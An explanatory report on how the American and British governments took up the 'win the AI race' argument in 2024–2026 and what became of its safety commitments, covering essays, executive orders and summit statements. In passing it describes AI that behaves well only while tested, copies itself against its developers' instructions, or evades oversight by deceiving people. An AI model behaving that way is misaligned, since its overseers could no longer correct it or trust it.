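# How governments took up the "win the AI race" message, and what became of its safety half, 2024–2026

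## What was the "lead the race to make AI safe" message?

In 2024 several prominent people in the American AI industry urged democratic governments to stay ahead of authoritarian rivals, especially China, in building advanced AI. Their full argument was that AI is dangerous, so democracies should lead in building it and use their lead to make it safe. This hybrid message has a race half (staying ahead of rivals) and a safety half (using the lead for testing, safety research, rules, international agreement and, if needed, slowing down). From late 2024 onward the US and UK governments took up much of the race half. It is harder to establish what happened to the safety half, because officials dropped some parts of it, renamed others and later brought some back.

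### Frontier models, loss of control and the rivalry with China

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. During training, software adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well on enormous quantities of text and practice tasks. The weights are stored as a computer file, so anyone who copies the file has the model. A good training score is only limited evidence of how the model will behave in situations the developers never tried.

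Some researchers fear loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. People judge a model largely by its behavior, which becomes harder when they can no longer follow its work. A capable enough system might also behave well only while it is being tested. These researchers worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, and less about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, including AI research. But if AI systems take over AI research, progress could speed up so much that superintelligence follows AGI within months, a prospect known as an intelligence explosion.

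Aschenbrenner published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, after leaving the AI company OpenAI. He called controlling AI much smarter than people an unsolved technical problem, and he expected AGI around 2027. Many researchers expected it much later. In August 2024, Lawfare said that surveyed AI researchers did not see even odds of automating work like AI research until 2060, and that a longer wait would remove the need for desperate measures.

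China entered the argument because a lead in AI might bring a military advantage. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner illustrated the possible size of that advantage with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but a coalition with weapons some 20 to 30 years more advanced beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He argued that superintelligent systems doing military research could open a similar technological gap in a year or two, so whoever built them first would dominate everyone else. This is speculation, and he granted that scientific limits and practical frictions could slow things down. But the argument explains why people who took superintelligence seriously began to measure a lead in months.

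The United States was ahead in 2024 and had already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Aschenbrenner thought its lead was fragile. Chinese firms could apparently make chips of the same generation as the A100 from Nvidia, the dominant American chip designer, though at two to three times the cost for the same performance. In a decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total, and the largest computing clusters would need power above all. American companies held the algorithms and model weights, and he thought Chinese intelligence could easily defeat their security.

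### The argument in five steps

Nobody set out the hybrid message as a formal proof. Laid out as one, it runs like this:

1. Advanced AI is dangerous, because people could misuse it on a vast scale and because it might escape human control.
2. Someone will build it. If the careful abstain, the less careful carry on without them.
3. A developer with a comfortable lead can afford precautions that a developer in a close race cannot.
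4. Democracies would be better leaders than authoritarian states.
5. So democracies should lead in building advanced AI, and should spend the lead on safety.

Spending the lead means using an advantage over rivals to go slower and more carefully, instead of extending it. Aschenbrenner contrasted a lead of two years with a lead of two months, and gave six months as an example of the delay developers might need to check that a new system was under control. On those figures, a country two years ahead that stopped for six months would still be 18 months ahead, while a country two months ahead would end up four months behind. This assumes that the rival keeps to its own pace and steals nothing. A thief who copied the weights would wipe out the lead at once, which is why Aschenbrenner writes so much about protecting American laboratories.

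The third step is about whether a leader could be cautious, but the conclusion requires that the leader actually will be, and nothing in the first four steps ensures this. To support the conclusion, the argument needs a rule, an institution, or at least a description of when the leader should stop racing and be cautious. The three best-known texts of 2024 differ most on this point.

### Three texts of 2024

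*Situational Awareness* has the fullest version of this message. In its closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner called his position "AGI Realism" and set it against two camps, the "doomers" who wanted an indefinite pause and the enthusiasts who denied the risks. Its three tenets were that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "we need to not screw it up." Under the third, he wrote that people cannot yet fully control what they are building.

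He also wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* that whoever held a healthy lead could "cash in" parts of it. Developers might delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or devote a large fraction of their computing power to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He opposed a pause while the race was undecided and China could catch up, but favoured a brief one at a dangerous moment if the developers were well ahead.

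He distinguished a national lead from a company's lead. An American laboratory might be two years ahead of China but only weeks ahead of an American rival, so it could not slow down alone without losing its place. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he therefore wrote that Western laboratories would have to coordinate if they wanted to "spend some of our lead". He did not trust regulation to bring this about. He thought careful evaluations and safety standards might suit a slower technology, but an intelligence explosion would require weekly decisions based on ambiguous data. His answer was a government-led project, under way by 2027 or 2028, with the laboratories merged into it in some form and a military-style chain of command deciding the trade-offs. He admitted that he was not confident such a project would be competent.

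An early safety treaty with China seemed "fanciful" to Aschenbrenner. He argued from the history of arms control that when the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' head start on superintelligence could decide everything, the incentive to cheat would be too strong for any treaty to hold. He thought the deal should come later, once it was clear that America would win. America could then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for a regime of nonproliferation and safety norms.

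So the most safety-minded of the three texts postpones much of its safety half. It is also more specific about leading than about safety. Under "America must lead", Aschenbrenner listed things a government could start on immediately: more power stations, computing clusters on American soil, and tighter security at the laboratories. Under "not screw it up", he asked for good people and a new level of seriousness. He named no test result or event that should trigger a delay. The nearest he came was an unresolved dilemma in *IV. The Project*, where measurements of a system's alignment look ambiguous and a three-month delay seems wise, but then a report arrives that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

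Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote for a much wider audience in *Who will control the future of AI?*, an opinion article in the Washington Post of 25 July 2024. He presented a choice between a future in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and one in which authoritarian states use it to entrench themselves. "There is no third option," he wrote. He set four tasks. American companies should build strong security to prevent the theft of weights and training data and keep the American-led coalition ahead. The country should build far more data centres and power plants, and train more people. The government should settle its policy on export controls and foreign investment. The world should work out new ways to set norms for AI, "with a particular focus on safety" and a role for poorer countries.

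Most of what the article says about safety comes under that last task, which Altman said would require a continuing dialogue with China. He offered some models: a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, a link between the AI safety institutes that countries such as Britain and Japan were setting up, and an organisation like the one that coordinates internet domain names. These proposals for international coordination go further on China than Aschenbrenner was willing to go at that stage. But the dangers Altman described all come from hostile governments, which might spy on their citizens or build cyberweapons. He did not mention slowing down or the risk of AI systems escaping control. Near the end he wrote that nobody can have AI with great benefits and small risks unless the democratic vision prevails. This makes victory a condition of safety but leaves out what the victor should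 then do.

On the day the op-ed appeared, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* objected that better cybersecurity and clear export controls were not enough. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, also written at the time, found an undertone in the op-ed that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

The third text was *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay published in October by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, another leading AI company. It described the good that AI could do in medicine, economic development and other fields, and discussed geopolitics in its section on peace and governance. Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself. He argued that better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats, so democracies needed the upper hand when powerful AI arrived.

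Amodei's "best guess" at a method was an "entente strategy", a term he took from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer a share in the benefits to every country that supported it (the carrot). As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to stop competing and take the same bargain.

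A plan to use the lead for safety would start from a temporary advantage, but in this passage Amodei did not propose using the time for testing or for a slower pace. He hoped that democracies might turn their superiority in AI into a "durable advantage", and the wise decisions he asked for concerned the balance between carrot and stick. Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a critical reply from the same month, identified "scaling quickly" as the crucial phrase.

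Amodei opened the essay by saying that he thinks and talks a lot about AI's risks, and he had chosen this time to write about its benefits, so it would be unfair to read the passage as indifference to safety. Looking back in 2026, he wrote that it had been clear to Anthropic that AI might one day misbehave on its own in ways that could threaten humanity. By July of that year he was calling for mandatory safety testing, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), while Anthropic still wanted democracies to hold a "commanding lead", as it wrote in *2028 AI leadership*. Still, an official who read only the entente passage in 2024 would have found a plan for winning but no guidance on how to use the time gained.

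### Why the two halves come apart

The race half of the message needs only two of the five steps, "someone will build it" and "democracies would be better leaders". A minister who thinks loss of control is science fiction can accept both and conclude that the country should build data centres and keep chips from China. The claim that AI is dangerous even strengthens the case for racing, provided the danger is a hostile state with a powerful weapon. So a government can act on the race half alone without contradicting anything it has accepted.

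The safety half of the message depends on the race half for its political appeal, but the race half is appealing on its own. Precautions take time and money, and when they work nothing happens, which is hard to campaign on. A race offers industry, military strength and national prestige, and Altman promised that the new infrastructure would create jobs across the country. The race half also answers the objection politicians are most likely to raise to any precaution, which is that China will not take it. Without that answer, the proposal is for one country to slow down while its rival carries on. Aschenbrenner himself thought that people who called for a pause had failed to face the authoritarian threat.

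Timing widens the difference, because the plan calls for building chips and power stations now and using the lead for safety later. None of the three authors specified when, so a government can keep postponing the safety work and still claim to be following the plan. Aschenbrenner's case for a big lead was that a few months could decide whether one power dominates the world. Anyone who believes that will find it very hard to give up six months for additional checks, even when well ahead.

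Some measures, however, serve both halves of the message. Guarding model weights keeps China from catching up and keeps dangerous models away from terrorists. Export controls lengthen the lead, which, according to the third step of the argument, leaves more room for caution. A government that has so far only raced may therefore be building a lead that it intends to use for safety later. Outside observers can't distinguish it from a government that has no such intention, but they can look at what each could do for safety without waiting for a decisive lead.

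### Safety, security and the six items

Officials often use "safety" and "security" interchangeably, but the terms differ in scope. AI safety covers all serious harm from AI, including loss of control. AI security, in the governments' usage, stresses misuse and threats to the state. A terrorist who gets a model's help with a biological weapon is a concern under both. A model that copies itself to another computer against its developers' instructions, with no human attacker involved, is plainly a safety problem, but it can be overlooked when officials speak only of security. The theft of a model's weights by a foreign intelligence service is primarily a security problem. When Altman asked for "robust security measures", he meant protection against theft, and the purpose he gave was to keep the lead. The British government's testing body began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed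 the AI Security Institute in February 2025, though the new name doesn't by itself show that its work changed.

Six safety items make up the safety half in a form that outsiders can check, and each later case, whether a speech, a plan or an institution, comes up against the same six:

1. Admitting that AI could escape human control. A warning about criminals or hostile states is not enough.
2. Government testing of models before release. A state body has to examine the model itself, by agreement with the company or by law.
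3. Public money for safety research. Funds for data centres or for wider use of AI do not count.
4. Binding duties on developers. These are legal obligations, as distinct from voluntary pledges.
5. International coordination. Governments agree with one another on how to handle the risks; a pact to sell chips to allies is something else.
6. Readiness to slow down. The government has stated conditions, legal powers or at least a declared willingness to delay development.

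Only the last of these directly uses a lead in the race, and a government in second place could do the other five. A government can also drop one item and keep another. For example, it may go on testing models after its ministers have stopped mentioning loss of control.

The same checklist shows how much of the safety half was in the three texts to begin with. The entries for Amodei cover only the entente passage.

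| Safety item | Situational Awareness | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting possible loss of control | Yes, plainly | No | No |
| Government testing before release | Doubts that evaluations and standards would suffice | Would link up safety institutes; no mention of testing before release | No |
| Public money for safety research | Wants much computing power for alignment research, and a government-led project | No; suggests a fund for computing capacity | No |
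| Binding duties on developers | Prefers a government-led project to regulation | No; speaks of norms | No |
| International coordination | Yes, once victory is clear | Yes, including dialogue with China | A bargain in which rivals give up competing |
| Readiness to slow down | Yes, for months, from well in front | No | No |

Two more terms describe how governments used this advice. Selective uptake occurs when a government adopts one part of a piece of advice but leaves out the part attached as a condition. Drift occurs when a government changes, over time, which halves of the hybrid message it repeats and acts on. The table matters for both because a government can only leave out a condition that somebody attached. An administration that took its plan from Aschenbrenner but never prepared to slow down would clearly be engaging in selective uptake. One that followed Altman's article could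 build the power plants, guard the weights, tighten the export rules and open a dialogue with China, and so do nearly everything he asked without placing a single legal duty on developers. More fundamentally, critics also argued that talk of a race between nations helps cause one, which is the thesis of *Against Aschenbrenner*. If they are right, "someone will build it" is partly a result of the message, and the race half of the argument loses one of its two premises.

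## How much of the safety half had governments adopted by the end of 2024?

By the end of 2024, the American and British governments had both tested some frontier models before release, named loss of control as a risk in official documents, and discussed AI risks with other governments. But most of this depended on the goodwill of companies or of whoever was in office. The only binding duty on frontier developers in either country was an American reporting requirement, and neither government had agreed to slow AI development.

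### What Biden's 2023 order required

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, seven months before Aschenbrenner published. An executive order instructs the president's departments, and it can bind companies only where Congress has already given the government some power over them. For that authority, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intention to develop, a "dual-use foundation model".

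The order defines such a model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The last example comes close to loss of control, and it was part of the definition used for the reporting duty.

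Companies in scope had to report their training plans and the security around them, who held their models' weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and harmful behaviour. Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance for these tests. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

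A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply to a model that nobody has built yet, so the White House order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, about eleven and a half days, to reach the general threshold, and longer in practice because real training never runs at the theoretical maximum. The duty was meant for the next generation of models. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the general threshold.

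It was also only a duty to inform. A developer did not have to pass a test, obtain a licence or wait for a reply before releasing a model, and under the interim rules a company that had run no red-team tests had no results to hand over. The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun to use its powers. In September the department proposed a rule for quarterly reports, but had not completed it when Biden left office. Because the duty rested on an executive order, a new president could end it, and Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

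### How the 2024 memorandum joined leading to safety

Biden's order had already tied American leadership to safeguards. He wrote that leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes", and he wanted to promote safety principles abroad, including among America's competitors. The order also called for a national security memorandum on AI, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024. The memorandum had a classified annex and, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, was nearly 40 pages long.

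Much of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is about staying ahead. Biden made it a national security priority to bring in skilled foreigners, told officials to speed up permits for data centres and the power stations and transmission lines they need, and ordered the intelligence agencies to look for weak points in the AI supply chain. The memorandum classed model weights as "critical technical artifacts", which the government should help keep out of foreign hands. These measures cover most of what Altman had asked for in July.

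The first of the memorandum's three objectives combines the two halves: "the United States must lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI." Biden argued that each half supported the other. Testing would help preserve American leadership because the country had historically led both on technology and on the tests and standards that make people willing to adopt it. Leadership would help safety because a United States that fell behind could do less to limit accidents and misuse, or to stop the spread of what he called digital authoritarianism.

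This is a hybrid message, but it differs from Aschenbrenner's on the point that matters most for the sixth safety item. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead large enough to allow a delay. The White House memorandum presents safety and speed as always helping each other, so it never addresses which should give way. Biden came closest to addressing this when he asked for "responsible speed", but the danger he mentioned in the same sentence was losing ground to competitors.

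The memorandum was much more specific about testing. The Commerce Department had announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. Biden now made it the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing before and after release. Its unclassified tests would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy". Within 180 days, and "subject to private sector cooperation", it was to seek to test at least two frontier models before their release. Besides weapons risks, testers would check whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour on its own, or automate the building of other models that could do the same. The National Security Agency would run classified tests for cyberattacks, and the Department of Energy would handle nuclear risks.

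If the institute found that a model could significantly harm public safety, it would tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but it could not block a release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their major new models. US government testing had begun by the end of the year, with the institute and its British counterpart jointly testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

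Most of the memorandum's other provisions on testing were still plans. The earliest deadline among them, which gave the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy 120 days, fell on 21 February 2025. The two model tests were due by 22 April and the institute's first annual report by 21 July. All these dates came after Trump's inauguration, so Biden was largely setting work for a successor who was free to drop it.

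The memorandum did less for safety research. Biden told eight departments and agencies to prioritise research on AI safety and trustworthiness, "as appropriate", but specified no funding for it. The National Science Foundation had already started a grant programme for safe AI systems in 2023, partly with philanthropic funds, and Congress had allowed up to $10 million for the US AISI.

The memorandum also defined "AI safety" as reducing harm from malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents and unintended behaviour, and "AI security" as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and damage. Misuse by terrorists was therefore a safety problem under Biden's definitions, although officials later tended to call it a security problem.

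Even a document this explicit about safety could be read mainly for its message about the race. In *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Castro (2024) noted that the document's first objective was leadership in safe and trustworthy AI. But he concluded overall that the administration took seriously the threat of losing the global AI race.

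### The Commission's Manhattan Project

Less than four weeks after Biden signed the memorandum, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advised Congress to race on AI and attached no safety condition. Congress created the bipartisan commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The USCC sent Congress its annual report on 19 November 2024 (*2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). Its *Recommendations* lists the AI proposal first, as "Key Recommendation I".

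The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, then added that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence.

They recommended that Congress give the executive branch the authority and money for multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". They also recommended that the Secretary of Defense give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the government's system for defence orders, which requires suppliers to fill those orders first. That system rests on the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used to obtain safety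 reports. The recommendation does not cover testing, alignment research, control of the finished system, or what the United States should do with AGI once it has it.

Safety comes up elsewhere in the chapter, mainly in a box on diplomacy, where the USCC recounts that China attended the Bletchley Park summit, agreed with Biden to hold talks on AI risk, supported an American resolution at the United Nations, and met American officials in Geneva in May 2024. The commissioners called this "surface-level engagement" and complained that China would make no firm commitments on military AI. On open models, which anyone can download and adapt, they mentioned safety as one argument for keeping models closed, but their own concern was that open models help Chinese companies catch up. They also reported that experts in both countries feared AI could speed up a military crisis, but they made none of these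 concerns a condition of the AGI programme.

The omission is more striking because the same chapter describes an American lead. Industry insiders had told the New York Times in February 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, put the gap at two years or more. By June, however, some analysts thought that two Chinese models had reached GPT-4's level on some measures. If Tsai was right, the United States already had roughly the lead that Aschenbrenner thought it could partly give up for the sake of caution, but the commissioners wanted to extend it.

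The recommendation closely resembles Aschenbrenner's government-led project, but it does not mention him, and the resemblance alone does not show that the commissioners borrowed the idea. He had wanted the state to take charge partly so that a chain of command could decide when to slow down. The USCC version keeps the state funding and the urgency but omits that purpose. The Commission can only advise, and Congress set up no such programme in 2024, so the recommendation is weak evidence of what the American government was doing at the time. It does show that an official body could propose the race half without the safety half before the change of president, so Trump's arrival alone cannot explain the split.

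### Britain's institute and its promised law

The British government had started earlier on testing. In 2023 it set up a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI. That November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risk at the Bletchley Park summit, where the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also launched the taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). Its mission, according to its founding paper, was to minimise surprise to the United Kingdom and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The institute would test advanced systems, carry out safety research, and share information with other governments and researchers. The paper listed loss of control among the things to test for, alongside misuse and harm to society.

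The same paper stated that the institute was not a regulator. Companies gave it access voluntarily, as in the United States, and it could not stop them from releasing a model. The main difference was that the UK AISI had far more money and could hire researchers from the leading laboratories. It also began to fund outside research through an £8.5 million grant programme, which the government announced in May 2024.

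Sunak had argued against rushing to regulate, saying that a government should not write laws for a technology it did not yet understand. But in its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, which would have turned the fourth safety item into law. Labour won the election with a large majority.

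The promise soon became vaguer. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's programme for the session of Parliament, ministers said they would seek to establish appropriate legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but their list of planned bills did not include one on AI. In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a law the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and make the institute independent of ministers. The government had published no bill by the end of 2024 and postponed it again during 2025. Trump's election may have contributed to the later delays, but it cannot explain the bill's absence from the July list, which came before it.

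The AI Opportunities Action Plan shows the new government's priorities. Ministers commissioned it in July 2024 from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit. They published it on 13 January 2025 and committed to taking forward all 50 of its recommendations. Clifford proposed a twentyfold increase in publicly controlled computing capacity by 2030, special zones where data centres would get planning permission and power more quickly, and a national library of public data. He also proposed a unit to help build British AI companies, because he wanted Britain to make AI as well as buy it.

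Clifford advised the government to keep supporting the UK AISI and to let it grow. But he treated Britain's light regulation as an advantage to preserve, and asked regulators to report each year on how they had helped innovation. His plan also shows that the race half need not be about China. He argued for speed mostly as a way to get growth, productivity and better public services, and a minister could accept all of that without any view on whether democracies should be first to build superintelligence.

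### Had either government agreed to slow down?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Neither government imposed one or set conditions under which it would. Biden's order aimed to address the risks of AI "without unduly reducing its benefits", and the published part of his memorandum contains no trigger for a delay. The classified annex might contain one, though a government that had made such a commitment would have had good reason to tell its rivals.

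Companies came closest to making a commitment. At the May 2024 Seoul summit, hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen AI developers promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep within those limits. British officials helped to obtain that pledge, so they evidently thought that stopping could sometimes be right. But each company chose its own limits, and no government took on a duty or a power to enforce them.

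Readiness to slow down was therefore missing before any drift began, so it would be unfair to accuse later governments of dropping it. They could drop the other five items, though in Britain the fourth was only a promise. In the table, "law" means the government could compel someone, and "voluntary practice" covers both cooperation with companies and spending that no law required. The checklist requires only words for the first item, so "words only" is not a criticism there.

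| Safety item | United States, end of 2024 | United Kingdom, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting possible loss of control | Words only: evasion of human control is part of a definition in the 2023 order | Words only: the UK AISI's founding paper lists loss of control |
| Government testing before release | Voluntary practice: the US AISI tests models by agreement | Voluntary practice: the UK AISI does the same with more money |
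| Public money for safety research | Voluntary practice, on a small scale | Voluntary practice: the UK AISI's own research and outside grants |
| Binding duties on developers | Law, but only a duty to report, which a president could revoke | Words only: a manifesto promise without a bill |
| International coordination | Voluntary practice: summits, talks with China, joint tests with Britain | Voluntary practice: summits, joint tests with the United States |
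| Readiness to slow down | Absent | Absent |

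## How did the summit speeches change from Bletchley Park to Paris and New Delhi?

In November 2023 the governments at the first AI summit warned of catastrophic harm from AI and of problems in controlling it. The statements from Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026 are mostly about access, investment and growth. The change began before Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris, which is its best-known sign. The French hosts' summit statement, which the US government refused to sign, already left out catastrophic risk.

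### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Officials have rarely described the dangers of AI as plainly as they did at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China, the United States and Britain, and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were concerned about intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said developers of the most powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility to test them, but created no legal duty. A smaller group of governments, without China, also met companies including OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss testing, according to the chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023).

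The speeches matched the text. On the first day of the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke in London about AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons that could endanger the existence of humanity. Sunak had said a week earlier that in the most extreme cases people could lose control of AI completely, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet.

In Seoul, six months later, the language became more exact but fewer countries signed. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) collects the summit's three texts. The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a short declaration that presents safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", with an annex on cooperation in safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement containing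 the firmest language on danger. They recognised "severe risks" from models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and from models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. China signed none of the three texts.

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the levels at which a frontier model's risks would become severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. An agreed threshold would have been a first step towards the sixth safety item, because a government must decide what counts as too dangerous before it can state the conditions under which it would slow development.

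The French summit's name signalled a shift away from safety months before Trump won the November 2024 election. The Bletchley signatories had looked forward to "future international AI Safety Summits", but in May 2024 the leaders in Seoul were calling the next one the AI Action Summit.

### What the Paris statement left out

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit's statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists six priorities: access to AI, openness and trustworthiness, innovation without market concentration, jobs, the environment, and coordination in governance. The signatories launched a platform for AI in the public interest and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use.

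The signatories of the Paris statement did include a paragraph on trust and safety, in which they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity". But the statement has nothing on catastrophic harm, weapons, loss of control, or the thresholds the Seoul ministers had wanted to discuss. It also doesn't mention the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The ministers had asked for that review before the summit, and it had come out less than two weeks earlier.

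The first list of signatories to the Paris declaration includes fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. China and India signed, but as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported, the United States and Britain did not. The Trump administration can hardly have set the summit's agenda, because Trump had been in office for three weeks and the French had been preparing since the previous spring. American negotiators may still have weakened particular phrases before their government decided not to sign.

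### Vance's speech from beginning to end

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on the second day. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he opened by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which was "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He said that conferences on new technology tended to be too risk averse, and that restricting AI now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He then made four points: American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs for American workers.

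Vance then said that the United States was the leader in AI and that his administration planned to keep it that way, with the most powerful systems built at home on American chips. He invited other countries to be partners and to copy the American approach. He credited the lead to "an open regulatory environment" that had encouraged companies to experiment and invest. In his account, a country loses its lead by being cautious, which is almost the reverse of the hybrid message that a lead gives a country room to be cautious.

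He then complained about European rules on online content and personal data, and about energy, saying that too many friendly countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids. The most quoted line of the speech comes from this passage on energy: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". It would be won by building, he said, from power stations to chip factories. So he was partly telling Europeans to build more power stations, but he chose to contrast building with safety rather than with planning delays or high energy prices.

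Vance then questioned the motives of people who ask for regulation. He said they are very often companies that already dominate the market, and that politicians should ask who benefits when one of them requests safety rules. The question is fair, since a large company can absorb legal costs that would bankrupt a small one, but the answer depends on the rule. Biden's reporting duty applied only above a very high computing threshold, so it covered the few companies that could afford training on that scale and spared the start-ups and graduate students Vance wanted to protect. His argument especially damaged the hybrid message because two of its best-known proponents ran OpenAI and Anthropic. An official who agreed with him could accept their advice about China and data centres while dismissing their warnings as self-interest.

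He did talk about security, saying that authoritarian states had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance, censorship and propaganda. He promised that his government would protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and block adversaries' routes to AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He also warned his hosts that buying subsidised technology from such regimes would chain them to an authoritarian master. These promises, together with the power stations, cover much of what Altman had asked for the previous July, but every danger in the passage comes from human adversaries.

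Vance ended his speech by talking about a sabre he had held the day before, which had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but wonderful tools for liberty in the right ones. He compared AI, which "could be conceived of as dangerous", to the sabre, and warned that holding back would change the future of what Lafayette and the American founders had begun. He added that this did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window, but focus matters". This was the last of five times he used the word "safety" in the speech, and the only time he conceded anything to safety concerns.

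### Did Vance drop the safety half or reject its premise?

A politician can drop the safety half of the message by accepting that AI is dangerous but not saying what the lead is for, or by denying the danger, which removes the reason for precautions. The first politician might respond to a reminder of what the advice said, but the second would need evidence that the danger is real.

Vance's speech doesn't fit either description neatly. He accepted that misuse is a danger, at least when the user is a hostile state. He never mentioned loss of control, though the American government had signed declarations on it at Bletchley Park and Seoul. His comparison of AI to a sabre leaves no room for that risk either. A sabre does nothing until somebody picks it up, so if AI is like one, all that matters is who holds it. Someone worried about loss of control would object that AI might act on its own.

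Besides urging America to lead, Vance replaced the argument for caution with an argument against it. He said that holding back was itself the danger, which makes it hard to add the safety half of the message back later.

Vance's Paris speech rejected the conclusion that danger calls for caution, but one speech is thin evidence of whether he believed in the danger itself. He was addressing a European audience about regulation, and leaving a subject out of a fifteen-minute speech is different from denying that it exists. In a New York Times interview in May 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. He didn't dismiss the scenario, but fell back on the second step of the hybrid message, that someone else will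 build it. This time he sounded more like someone who accepts the danger but sees no safe way to act on it.

### Were the others saying the same?

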